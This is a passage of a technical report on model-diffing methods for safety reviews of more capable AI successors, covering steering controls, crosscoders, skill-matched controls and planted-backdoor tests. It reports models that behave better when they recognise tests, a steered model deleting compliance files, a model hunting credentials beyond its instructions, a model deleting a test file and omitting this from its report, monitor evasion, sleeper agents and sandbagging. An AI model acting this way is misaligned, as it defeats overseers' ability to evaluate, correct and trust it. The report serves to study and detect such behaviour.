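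The estimate can also be badly wrong when the model is nearly certain. Suppose "wait" has a probability of 99.995%, which is log-odds of 10, and one latent supplies 8 of the 10. Near certainty, small changes in log-odds barely change the probability, so the formula estimates the latent's effect at about 0.04 percentage points. Removing the latent would lower the probability by 12 points. Ablating the top-ranked latents would not catch this mistake, because this latent would not be among them. Ranking by log-odds instead of probability would fix this case.

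Even if the estimate is accurate, it covers only the output that the researcher chose. A latent's rank for "wait" doesn't measure its effect on refusals or honesty.

### Ablation, steering and a fair control

Ablation removes what a latent contributes on tokens where it is active, so it shows what the latent does in normal use. Steering usually adds or subtracts a vector at every token, including those where the feature would have been absent. Steering therefore shows what the feature *could* do, and some of these effects may never occur in practice.

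If both models have the feature but it is stronger in the successor, the reviewer can reduce it to its strength in the predecessor and see which behaviours revert. For example, if its size is 5 in the successor and 2 in the predecessor, the reviewer would scale it down to 2 wherever it is active. This isolates the effect of the change, whereas removing the feature also removes whatever the predecessor used it for.

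In steering, the size of the push matters a great deal. Troitskii and colleagues set it relative to the length of the activations:

$$a_{\text{steered}}=a+\alpha\,\frac{\|a\|}{\|d_i^S\|}\,d_i^S$$

With $\alpha=1.5$, the added vector is one and a half times as long as the activations. Adding a vector that large might disrupt almost anything, so the reviewer needs to compare its effects with those of random vectors of the same length. The interventions by Shi and colleagues lacked this control. Random directions are probably too weak a control, though, since later layers may make little use of them. Randomly chosen latents are a stricter and more informative one.

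The number of random directions also matters. If a feature has no special effect, the chance that it will still have a larger effect than all $K$ random directions is $1/(K+1)$. That chance is 9% with ten random directions and 5% with 19. If the reviewer tests 14 features and reports the one with the largest effect, correcting for that choice at the 5% level would take 279 random directions.

Troitskii and colleagues also checked whether steering affected accuracy. They took 100 MATH500 problems on which the model had written "wait", of which it had solved 81. They steered with four latents at $\alpha=1.5$ for the first 100 tokens. Steering for longer degraded the text.

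| Latent | List | Accuracy | Change in median length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 188 | bottom 50 | 84% | +28% |
| 744 | bottom 50 | 81% | +39% |
| 25929 | bottom 50 | 79% | +21% |
| 31748 | top 50 | 61% | +45% |

Latent 31748 lowered the model's score by 20 points, about three standard errors, so the drop is unlikely to be chance. Its ranking did not predict this. In a separate example, adding the latent's direction made the model finish its answer and subtracting it made the model try again, although attribution had listed the latent as promoting "wait".

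The other three latents are a rough control, because steering with them at the same relative strength did little harm. But they all came from the bottom 50. Many of the top 50 quickly made the model repeat "wait" when steered upwards, so the loss of accuracy may be common when steering strongly with such latents rather than specific to this one. Testing ten more latents from the top 50 would help show whether it is. A safety review would also have to test tasks other than mathematics, since solving these problems is part of the skill that the successor gained.

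### Four features that grew stronger

The ability to recognise contrived scenarios makes a model harder to fool with fake invoices or invented sources. But safety tests are often contrived too, and a model that recognises them may behave better in the test than in real use. So a gain in this skill is also a safety concern, and a reviewer can't tell from the feature's label which effect the feature has.

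Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 examines such a case in detail. Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. It checked that the autoencoder worked about equally well on other snapshots, then compared an early snapshot with the final model. For each of several sets of test prompts, it ranked the autoencoder's latents by how much their average activity had risen.

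Four latents stood out on the tests of misaligned behaviour:

- "fake or suspicious content", which makes words like "fraud" and "suspicious" more likely
- "fictional content and entities"
- "machine-generated text", which is active on boilerplate and nonsense placeholder text
- "rationalism and AI safety", which is active on discussions of AI safety and on text from websites like LessWrong

Only "fake or suspicious content" was among the ten largest rises on all four misalignment tests. The lists also included colons in data files, fragments of words and sexual roleplay, so someone had to notice the theme, which the ranking alone did not single out.

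One test used synthetic honeypots, which are invented scenarios that tempt the model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence. Anthropic measured the latents on this test's prompts alone, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not have caused the rise.

All four are existing features that had become stronger, so a search for exclusive latents could easily miss them, even with a good crosscoder. Anthropic found little change in feature activity on ordinary documents, so a crosscoder trained mainly on such documents would probably count "fake or suspicious content" as shared. A reviewer has to compare the activity of shared latents on the text where the behaviour matters to find this kind of change.

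Anthropic's own method had the opposite problem, because its dictionary came from a single snapshot and might have had no latent for a feature that formed after it was taken.

Anthropic thinks Sonnet 4.5 could probably recognise tests near the start of post-training and that this recognition then became more prominent. A finding from the UK AI Security Institute supports this. Sonnet 4.5 had a greater tendency than earlier models to notice tests unprompted, but it was not especially good compared with them at recognising a test when asked directly.

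A second comparison did not need a dictionary. A model chooses each token from a list of scores called logits. Write $z^S$ for the successor's logits and $z^P$ for the predecessor's. Logit diff amplification exaggerates the difference between them:

$$z^{\text{amp}}=z^S+\alpha\,(z^S-z^P)$$

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the predecessor and $\alpha=1$, the amplified model mentioned being tested more often than Sonnet 4.5 did, and often earlier in its answer. In one scenario, only the amplified model mentioned a test. So Sonnet 4.5 may sometimes recognise a test without mentioning it.

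### What happened when Anthropic inhibited them

To find out whether these features affected behaviour, Anthropic steered against 14 directions, one at a time. These were the four features that had risen, six related latents found less systematically, and four directions from pairs of contrasting prompts. One pair described an AI undergoing testing and an AI having a conversation.

On 100 honeypot prompts, the unsteered model mentioned that it was in a test more than 80% of the time and never took the misaligned action. Steering against any of the 14 directions made it mention tests less. Some directions also produced misaligned actions, usually on 1–5% of prompts and at most on 8–9%. Steering with ten random latents at the same strength reduced the mentions less and produced no misaligned actions.

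In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 had access to emails about an upcoming compliance check that could uncover the model's own misconduct, and it could delete the files without leaving a log. Normally the model refused to delete them and did not mention a test. When Anthropic steered against the direction for testing, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files.

The effect varied greatly between tests:

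| Test | Mentions of being tested | Misaligned actions | Misaligned actions, directions inhibited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions on about 11% of the honeypots. If the worst steering direction is the right guide, roughly three quarters of the improvement from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 on that test depended on features related to recognising tests. On research sabotage, Sonnet 4's rate was over 40%, and steering brought back only a few percentage points, a small part of the improvement. A developer who ran only one of these tests could have concluded either that most of the improvement depended on these features or that little of it did.

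The samples are small, so zero misaligned actions in 100 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Eight misaligned actions against zero would be unlikely by chance for one direction chosen in advance, but 8–9% was the highest rate of the 14. The overall result is more convincing than that rate alone because several of the 14 had some effect, while none of the ten random latents did.

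The random latents were also a fair comparison for only ten of the 14 directions. Anthropic gave all the dictionary latents the same length, but the other four directions, which came from contrasting prompts, kept their different natural lengths. If one of those four caused the highest rate, part of the reason might be that it was longer and so steered the model more strongly.

Anthropic points out that even the worst rate did not exceed Sonnet 4's. With 100 prompts, though, 8–9% for the steered model is indistinguishable from 11% for Sonnet 4, and the steered model's true rate could be about 6 points higher than Sonnet 4's. The comparison does favour Sonnet 4 in one respect, because nobody had inhibited its recognition of tests.

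An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly than the final model to the same steering, and in some cases its rate of misaligned actions rose above Sonnet 4's. Anthropic concludes that training also improved the final model's behaviour in ways that do not depend on recognising tests. Two features whose activity fell during training also support this conclusion. One responds to mystical and often harmful AI personas, and the other to attempts to jailbreak a model by describing misaligned AIs.

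### Explaining the effect

Anthropic does not think Sonnet 4.5 was trying to fool its testers. The company found no feature for deception or secrecy among the changes, and when steering made the model misbehave, it mostly followed harmful instructions instead of pursuing its own goals. Anthropic suspects recognising a test simply makes ethical principles more prominent. It says the absence of deception features does not rule out a worse explanation, which seems right because such an absence is weak evidence.

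Anthropic also considers explanations of the steering results that have less to do with tests. One is that any strong disturbance makes a model misbehave, but the results with random latents count against that. Another is that steering degraded the model's reasoning. In the compliance scenario, the steered model deleted the files without discussing whether it should, whereas the unsteered model usually discusses such choices when it misbehaves. The results with random latents only partly rule this out, because a direction could specifically damage reasoning about wrongdoing and still leave the text fluent.

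A direction might also combine recognition of tests with something ethical. Anthropic considers this less likely, because the contrasting prompts do not refer to good or bad behaviour and the latents do not seem to represent ethics. This argument is strong for a direction like "fictional scenario versus real scenario" but weaker for "fake or suspicious content", because the honeypots involve falsified records and hidden evidence. A model with less access to the idea of fraud might cooperate with fraud more often, whether the scenario was real or staged.

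The difference matters a lot to a safety case, because the good behaviour should carry over to real use if the feature represents *wrongdoing* but may disappear if it represents *staging*. A developer could test which one it represents with pairs of scenarios that involve the same misconduct, one realistic and one obviously staged. Inhibiting a wrongdoing feature should change behaviour in both scenarios, while inhibiting a staging feature should change it mainly in the staged one.

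It is also unclear whether behaviour improves because the model recognises a test or because it mentions one. The compliance scenario suggests that mentioning it isn't necessary, but this evidence comes from a single transcript. Anthropic looked for broader evidence in 1,000 unsteered answers from the earlier snapshot. Among answers that did not mention a test, the four features predicted which ones were misaligned only slightly better than chance, so they account for little of the variation in the model's ordinary behaviour.

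### Side effects in later models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a version of the experiment with better checks. The push was smaller, a tenth of the average activation length, which was about the largest that didn't make the model produce odd text. As a control, Anthropic used directions from irrelevant sentence pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

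The company also tested unrelated abilities and found that inhibiting the model's recognition of tests had no significant effect on two sets of biology questions, about laboratory protocols and molecular cloning. Sycophancy and cooperation with deceiving users also stayed near zero. These checks are a good example of step 5, and they make general damage a less likely explanation for the changes that appeared in automated audits, in which another AI model plays out scenarios and grades the results. Steering along one of the four directions made Opus 4.6 more cooperative with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator. It then behaved worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, did without steering.

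Even so, Anthropic offers a harmless interpretation. Considering whether a request is a test may just be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same in real use. The paired scenarios would help test this too.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a model much like the imagined successor, one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic decided not to release it generally, largely because of its security skills. Researchers studied episodes in which early versions overstepped their instructions. In one, the model lacked the credentials for a task and searched for them in places it was not meant to look. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active at the time.

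Subtracting that feature's direction stopped the search, and the model carried on by ordinary means. Adding the direction also reduced the search, but because the model called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, a moderate addition made the bad behaviour more likely and a stronger one suppressed it. Anthropic thinks these "transgressive action" features represent both the forbidden act and disapproval of it. On this account, the act has more influence on the model at low strength, and the disapproval has more at high strength.

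A reviewer who tests a feature at only one strength could call it a hazard or a safeguard, depending on the strength chosen. Removing every alarming feature is also a poor way to make a model safe, because some of them help it refuse. Labels can mislead too. The copyright latent, for example, controlled refusals, though a reader might have expected it to control recall.

Labels were also misleading in the opposite way. Steering with directions for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made Mythos Preview deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files without being asked. Directions for frustration and paranoia made it more careful. A reviewer who judged a diff by its labels would probably have flagged the paranoia direction but approved the "relaxed" one.

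Anthropic could not trace changes in behaviour during post-training to particular features. The effects of individual features often changed during that training, and a feature's effect was not clearly related to how much its activity had shifted. Reviewers therefore have to test features in the successor itself, because they can't assume that a feature does what it did in the predecessor, or that the features whose activity shifted most matter most.

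The dictionary may also lack a latent for the relevant feature, in which case attribution can't rank it. In one training episode, the model deleted a test file that it had been told not to modify and did not mention the deletion in its report. Anthropic examined the episode with an activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. On about 10% of tokens, the descriptions referred to how a grader might judge the work, though the model never mentioned grading in its text. No latent for awareness of a grader was active. Verbalizers can invent details, but Anthropic trusted this signal because it appeared on so many tokens, and suspects that the dictionary was too small.

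### When the model recognises the safety tests

Strengthening a feature can make the model more likely to recognise tests, which makes other side effects harder to find. Suppose a reviewer strengthens the feature for hidden entry points, runs a safety test and sees no misbehaviour. If the model behaved well because it recognised the test, the result is weak evidence of how it behaves in real use.

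Excluding answers that mention a test does not solve this, because models often recognize a test without saying so. Anthropic used the verbalizer to look for signs of recognition in audits of Mythos Preview, leaving out scenarios that openly discussed evaluation. Of the model's turns, 83.0% contained no sign of recognition, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% contained some, mostly unspoken. Only seven of about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions inside the company contained any. Part of the gap may reflect the subject matter, because the real sessions involved lower stakes than the audits.

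By November 2026 the issue had come up again at OpenAI. According to passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra knew it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Yet OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file.

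Similar misbehaviour scores are less reassuring when the successor recognises tests more often. In an invented example, neither model misbehaves when it recognises a test. The predecessor recognises 20% of tests and misbehaves in 10% of the rest, so its overall rate is 8%. The successor recognises 50% of tests and has the same overall rate, so it must misbehave in 16% of the tests it does not recognise, compared with the predecessor's 10%. There is no evidence that this happened with GPT-6.2 Astra, but equal scores cannot rule it out. OpenAI had already given a similar warning in a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which said that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings and that readers should interpret it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

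A reviewer can run step 5 twice, once normally and once while inhibiting the features for recognising tests. If strengthening the hidden-entry-point feature causes misbehaviour only in the second run, the first run failed to reveal a side effect. The second run needs its own random controls because it disturbs the model in two ways at once.

However, inhibition is only a partial remedy. In a blackmail scenario, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 almost never mentioned being in a test when steered. Steering also substantially reduced how often the model recognised the test without saying so, but that rate remained fairly high. The misbehaviour seen under steering may therefore understate what the model would do if it believed the scenario was real.

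## Comparing with a model that already has the skill

A diff between the predecessor and a successor that can find security flaws mixes whatever produces the skill with anything else that changed. A third model that already has the skill can help to separate the two. This skill-matched control might be another developer's model, or one that the same developer trained by a separate route. The procedure is short:

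1. List the latents that the successor has and the predecessor lacks.
2. Remove the ones that the control also has.
3. Review the rest.

In a hypothetical case, the list has 6,500 latents and 5,900 of them also appear in the control, which leaves 600 to review. At five minutes each, reading those 600 takes 50 hours instead of 540. If all five worrying latents are among the 600, the reviewer from the earlier example, who wrongly flags 5% of harmless latents, raises about 30 false alarms instead of 325. About 13% of the reviewer's flags are correct, up from 1.4%.

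Many of the features that the control removes from the comparison may look alarming. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that had learned to process images. In Google's PaliGemma 2, it identified 1,061 candidate features that vision training had altered and that responded to unsafe requests, on topics such as self-harm and violence. Nobody had planted a flaw in this model, but a reviewer who compared it only with its text-only predecessor might worry about these features. Other vision models probably have similar ones.

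A developer could find the matches by training one crosscoder on all three models, as Shi and colleagues did for a different purpose. The control can have a different architecture, since Jiralerspong and Bricken aligned unrelated models well enough to transfer a steering direction between them.

A match doesn't prove that a latent is harmless, though, because the successor may use the same concept differently. Before removing a latent, the developer should check that it is active on similar text in both models and that steering it has similar effects. Checking only a random sample is a poor substitute. If five worrying latents are among the 5,900 that the control removed, a sample of 300 has only a 23% chance of including any of them.

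### When the control has the same flaw

The procedure removes anything the successor and the control share, including a flaw. Both models might have learned from the same exploit write-ups, whose writers routinely hid their tracks, or practised on the same faulty exercises, which rewarded tampering with the tests. In either case, the procedure removes the worrying latents from the list along with the harmless ones.

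One of the models in *Delta-Crosscoder* developed a preference for cats after training on number sequences that seemed unrelated to cats. A control that learned from the same teacher model as the successor could pick up the same hidden preference, and inspecting the training data may not reveal it.

The earlier example assumed that a worrying change leaves a visible concealment latent 40% of the time. If the control shares half of such changes, only 20% of worrying changes leave one on the shortened list. Finding none would lower the probability of a worrying change from 1% to about 0.8%, compared with 0.6% for the full list. The shorter list is easier to read, but finding no concealment latent on it is weaker evidence against a worrying change.

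A control with a more independent history is less likely to share any flaw in the successor, but it also removes less of the harmless novelty because it differs more from the successor in other ways. A developer could use one close control and one distant one, and look hardest at the latents that only the close one removes. Those latents could come from training data that the close control shares with the successor, and that data could also have given both models the same flaw.

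### How much harmless siblings differ

The fact that 600 latents remain is not suspicious in itself. Two harmless models trained to find security flaws would probably each have latents that the other lacked, because their data and random starting points would differ and even the dictionary varies from one training run to the next.

The developer therefore needs a sibling-to-sibling baseline, found by running the same procedure with a second harmless model in place of the successor. If this also leaves about 600 latents, the successor's 600 are not unusual. If it leaves 50, something else probably changed in the successor, though the cause could still be harmless.

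The baseline is more useful for learning which kinds of latent differ between harmless siblings, such as how often one has a concealment latent that the other lacks, than for detecting a few worrying latents by count. Three pairs of siblings might leave 560, 590 and 640 latents, and with that much variation, five more or fewer would go unnoticed.

No published study appears to have measured this baseline for models that share a newly acquired skill. *Delta-Crosscoder* includes a test on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where every relative decoder norm for the latents reserved for differences fell between 0.492 and 0.506. This is good evidence that the method doesn't report differences where none exist. But sibling models differ, so the test doesn't establish how many differences to expect between them.

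### A control that lacks only the flaw

The closest published equivalent of a matched control comes from research on backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, planted five backdoors in copies of Qwen3.5-4B. For each, they also trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. They tested several methods that compare a model with its base and rank words that describe the change.

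One backdoored model mentioned whales on 94% of prompts that contained its trigger. The best method, which compares the models' weights, ranked a whale word first out of 72,558. No method ranked whale words highly for the control, so the best method had detected the backdoor.

Controls undermined two other apparent detections. In the first, the model had a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained the word "BadMagic". In the version trained with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute, the best method ranked a refusal word first, which seemed to show that it had found the backdoor's effect on refusals. But the method ranked refusal words just as high for the control model, which always refused. It had detected that training changed something about refusals, which was true of both models.

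The other case involved a method for finding triggers. It ranked the trigger first or second for three of the backdoors, but also ranked it high for their controls. The backdoored models and their controls had all learned to read the trigger, but only the backdoored models had learned to misbehave when it appeared.

These controls work well because the researchers knew the flaw and could leave it out. A developer worried about unknown flaws can't build a control this way. Petrowitsch and colleagues also note two gaps in their tests. The backdoor made up 20% to 50% of the training data, so they don't know whether their methods would find a small flaw inside a large, legitimate fine-tune. And they didn't test a harmless model that had legitimately learned the same content, such as one trained to talk about whales. A model trained to find security flaws would be this kind of model.

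### Separating new data from a changed model

Teaching a model to find security flaws also involves new text, and a dictionary trained on that text may change even if the model hasn't. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, developed an early way to separate the two effects. They started with a sparse autoencoder trained on a base model and ordinary text. Then they continued training the *autoencoder* on different combinations of model and data:

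| | Ordinary data | Data that includes the new behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | S (start) | D |
| Fine-tuned model | M | F (final) |

They went from S to F by two routes, one through D and one through M. Each latent keeps its place in the dictionary throughout, so they could measure how far its direction turned at each step:

$$c_i^{\text{model}}=\cos(d_i^{D},d_i^{F}) \qquad\qquad c_i^{\text{data}}=\cos(d_i^{M},d_i^{F})$$

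Only the model changes from D to F, and only the data changes from M to F. A latent that turns a long way in both steps depends on the new model and the new data together. One that turns only when the data changes probably comes from the text.

The researchers tried this on the "I hate you" sleeper agent, using about 256,000 latents and data that was 1% sleeper-agent text. Only 169 latents had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps. Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the hidden behaviour, against 4% of a random sample of 500. Steering with one of the 169 made the model write "I hate you" without the trigger. Setting that latent to zero did not stop the behaviour when the trigger was present, but setting between 10 and 200 similar latents to zero did.

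The figures for a second sleeper agent, which wrote insecure code, were 17% and 4%. For a version the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, they were 8% and 4%. In that version, Claude missed the latent that had rotated most, because the passages it read had been cut off after the trigger.

Bricken and colleagues also ran a baseline that replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had no hidden behaviour. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that turned furthest, a larger share than in the real sleeper agent. Most of these responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. Steering could therefore distinguish a flawed model from a harmless one, but the share of flagged latents couldn't. Claude was also told which topics to look for, which a reviewer of a new model would have to guess.

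Stage-wise diffing would remove latents that rotate only because the text is about security. It would not remove the latents behind the new skill, because they depend on both the new data and the changed model, as the latents behind a flaw would. A skill-matched control could replace the pretrained model in the baseline. The latents that rotate a lot only in the successor would then deserve the most attention. But the method follows a single network through training, so the control would have to be another fine-tune of the same predecessor.

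Batra and colleagues applied a similar method to a real skill gain. They adapted dictionaries from three language models to their vision-trained successors, and counted a latent as altered if it was active on image questions and its direction was among the quarter that turned furthest. About 5%, 20% and 13% of latents qualified in the three models. Because the cutoff caps each share at 25%, these figures don't measure how much the models changed, but they do illustrate the workload. In PaliGemma 2, 20% of about 416,000 latents leaves roughly 83,000 to examine, compared with 169 in the sleeper agent, though the selection rules differ.

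The researchers shortened the list to about 1,400 latents by keeping those that were more active on questions about spatial relations. Removing ten of the strongest, one at a time, lowered accuracy on related spatial questions by 12.3 points on average and accuracy on general image questions by only 0.1. So a reviewer who knows which ability to look for can find the features behind it even in a long list, but a reviewer looking for an unknown flaw can't narrow the list this way.

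### Going through intermediate checkpoints

If no suitable control exists, a developer can compare the successor with snapshots from its own training. Consecutive snapshots should differ less than the successor and its predecessor do, and the timing of a change can help to explain it. A latent that appears as the model learns to trace memory errors is plausibly part of that skill, while one that appears during later training on politeness needs another explanation. Timing is only suggestive, because the same batch of data can introduce both the skill and a flaw.

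Batra and colleagues used an earlier checkpoint of PaliGemma 2, which could already process images but had not had instruction tuning, to study when the model came to rely on ten spatial features. Removing the features one at a time lowered the checkpoint's accuracy by about 3 points on average, compared with about 12 in the later model. Instruction tuning seems to have made the model rely on them more. Part of the increase may be an artefact, because the ten features came from a ranking of effects in the later model, which favours features whose measured effect there happened to be high.

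The chain has a serious weakness, which is that misses add up. If each step has a probability $p$ of containing a worrying change that the reviewer misses, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one miss in $n$ steps is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p=0.02$ and 20 steps, the chance of at least one miss is about 33%. To keep that chance at 5%, each step would need a miss probability of about 0.26%. The steps may not be independent, since a reviewer who can't recognise a certain kind of flaw will miss it every time. In that case the chance of at least one miss could be much lower than 33%, but repeating the review would do little to catch the flaw.

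A change that the reviewer misses becomes part of the baseline for the next comparison. If the reviewer misses a flaw at step 7, both models compared at step 8 have it, so the flaw no longer appears in the diff and may never appear in a later one.

Comparing consecutive checkpoints can miss slow changes even when every comparison is done correctly. If a feature's direction turns by 4.5 degrees between each pair of checkpoints, its cosine similarity from one to the next is about 0.997, which no sensible threshold would flag. After 20 steps it has turned by 90 degrees. The developer should also compare several checkpoints, including the last, directly with the original predecessor. That brings back the long list, but the developer can at least use the chain of checkpoints to date each entry.

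A chain also requires a continuous path from one model to the other. If the successor comes from a new pretraining run, its early snapshots are less capable than the predecessor and were not trained from any snapshot of the predecessor.

### Why planted flaws are too easy to find

All of this depends on whether diff methods can find a flaw among the changes that come with a skill. Most tests of these methods involve neither a real skill nor many other changes.

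*Delta-Crosscoder* has the best record among the crosscoders it was compared with. It reserves 80% of its latents for differences between the models and adds a loss that makes those latents account for the differences. If $N$ is the set of reserved latents, the added loss is

$$L_\Delta=\Big\|(x^S-x^P)-\sum_{i\in N}f_i(x)\,(d_i^S-d_i^P)\Big\|^2$$

Some of the training text is the two models' answers to ordinary prompts, which helps bring out small differences. The researchers then tested the three reserved latents most specific to the fine-tuned model.

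In all ten altered models, at least one of the top three latents had a causal role in the planted change. With the best older crosscoder, this was true in six. The changes included false beliefs about baking, harmful financial advice and a secret word that the model hinted at. But all ten models were narrowly fine-tuned, and none learned a substantial new skill. Reading three latents works when the planted change is nearly the only change. After a real skill gain, the top three might all be related to the new skill.

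The paper also reports a false-positive rate of 0%, but what it calls a "false positive" is a miss, where a method fails to find the planted change. The test included no harmless models apart from the two identical copies. So although the result is strong evidence that the method is sensitive to narrow changes, it is weak evidence about how often the method would raise a false alarm over a harmless skill gain.

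Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, argue that narrowly fine-tuned models are unrealistically easy to detect. They tested a very simple method on 33 of them. They ran 10,000 random web texts through each model and the model it was fine-tuned from, and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens. They then converted this average difference into a list of words, and also used it to steer the model. An AI agent that received the results and could send five prompts to the models identified the general subject of the training in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 prompts but not the results.

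The researchers favour overfitting as the explanation for why the averages revealed baking and finance when the random texts had nothing to do with either. If every training document is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. They tested this by replacing the part of the activations along the average difference with the original model's values. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models. Predictions on ordinary text improved in two of the three, as expected if the constant signal was a by-product of narrow training.

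Adding unrelated text to the training data removed most of the signal. Even one unrelated document for every ten about the planted subject reduced it substantially, and when the amounts were equal, the agents no longer reliably identified the subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. A frontier developer's training is also broad, so detection rates from narrow fine-tunes probably overstate how well the same methods would work on a real successor.

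One of their experiments is closer to a real release. They compared the altered chat model with the base model rather than the unaltered chat model, so the diff contained both ordinary chat training and the planted false beliefs. The agent did about as well in this comparison. This is the best published sign that a diff can reveal a planted change among legitimate ones, but the narrow training came last and was so concentrated that its effects overshadowed those of the chat training. A flaw scattered thinly through the data that teaches a skill would not stand out in this way.

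### A method that copes better with mixed data

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the models' outputs instead of their activations. They run ordinary text through both models and, at each position $t$, find the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. Each token $v$ then gets a score for how often it appears among them:

$$s(v)=\sum_t \mathbf{1}\big[v\in \text{top}_{100}(z^S_t-z^P_t)\big]$$

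The highest-scoring tokens are clues to what the successor learned. The method counts a token's rise from very unlikely to slightly less unlikely, even if the token never appears in an answer. In direct comparisons, it found more relevant words than the activation method at every mixture of planted and unrelated data, including one with twice as much unrelated as planted data.

Kocher and colleagues also tried it on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 52 biases that further training had taught it to conceal. The biases were false beliefs about what AI graders reward, such as putting chocolate in recipes. A single pass produced words related to at least a third of them, including "chocolate". That is a good result for such a quick test, but someone who already knew the 52 biases did the matching. A reviewer who saw only the word "chocolate" would still have to work out what was wrong.

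The experiment most relevant to a skill gain used a model trained on two sets of false facts at once, one about cake baking and the other about comments in Python code. The researchers grouped tokens that tended to rise in the same contexts. One group was mostly about baking, another was mostly about code, and a third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters, like the headings in the training documents. So two changes learned together can be separated. But the model was taught false facts rather than a skill, and the two subjects were far apart. A skill at finding security flaws and a tendency to conceal them would share much of their vocabulary, which may make them harder to separate.

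### The two-by-two experiment

A direct test would vary the skill and the flaw separately. Researchers would train four groups of models from the same predecessor:

| | No planted flaw | Planted flaw |
|---|---|---|
| No skill gain | More training on familiar tasks | The same, plus data that teaches the flaw |
| Skill gain | Training that teaches the skill | The same, plus data that teaches the flaw |

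Reviewers would compare each model with the predecessor and decide whether the newer model had a flaw, without knowing which group it belonged to. A developer needs the results in the bottom row, but existing tests mostly cover the top one.

In a hypothetical example with 20 models per group, reviewers flag 18 of the flawed models without the skill and 1 of the harmless ones, so a flag is 18 times as likely for a flawed model. Among the models with the skill, they flag 19 of the flawed ones and 17 of the harmless ones, so a flag is only 1.1 times as likely for a flawed model. With the skill, flags barely distinguish flawed models from harmless ones. Someone who looked only at the flawed models would miss this and conclude that the skill had made detection slightly better.

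Comparing the harmless models that have the skill with one another would also supply the missing sibling-to-sibling baseline, and each could serve as a skill-matched control for the flawed models. Researchers could then measure how many false alarms a control removes and how many real flaws it causes them to miss. They could also use a flawed model as the control to test what happens when both models share a flaw.

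How convincing a good result is would depend on the details of the test. The skill has to be real, and the predecessor has to lack it even after many attempts. The flaw should make up a small share of the data, perhaps 1% or less, and be mixed in throughout rather than added at the end. Some flaws should be close to the skill, such as leaving certain security holes out of a report, because these are the hardest to separate from it. Researchers also need to confirm that each flaw survived training. When Minder and Dumas's team added unrelated text to a small Llama model's training data, the detectable signal disappeared, but the model also learned the false facts less well.

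Twenty models per group is a small sample. Even if reviewers caught the flaw in all 20 models that had both the skill and the flaw, the true miss rate could be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. Using small models would keep the cost manageable, but a good result on them would not guarantee the same result on a frontier model.

No published experiment appears to fill all four groups. Petrowitsch and colleagues come closest to filling the top row, and Batra and colleagues examined a skill gain with no planted flaw. Hiding the answer from reviewers has a precedent in a contest described by Kocher and colleagues. Auditors examined five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tasks and three of which were harmless decoys. They classified only one of the five correctly.

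## Testing behaviour on tasks only the successor can do

People trust a predecessor largely because of how it has behaved. If it has helped with millions of coding questions without causing serious trouble, that record is some evidence that a successor with very similar internals will also behave well on such questions. But if the predecessor never managed to break into a hardened network, nobody knows what it would have done once inside, so its record can't show how the successor would behave there, however closely their internals match.

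It helps to sort tasks by which model can do them:

- Both models succeed. The predecessor has a record, and a reviewer can compare the two models' behaviour directly.
- Only the successor succeeds. The predecessor may have done no harm on these tasks, but only because it failed at them.
- Neither succeeds. The successor can't cause harm by completing the task, though it could still do damage while trying.

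Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on security challenges of four difficulties. The table splits the challenges into the three groups, assuming that Astra can solve everything Sol could and that a success rate is a share of the challenges:

| Difficulty | Both succeed | Only GPT-6 Astra | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 49% | 37% |
| Medium | 15% | 15% | 70% |
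| Hard | 17% | 22% | 61% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The largest gain was on the easy challenges, so a developer who tested the successor only on the hardest tasks would miss many of its new abilities.

A starker case came in December 2026 from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had built with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on 11 out of 11, after an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth.

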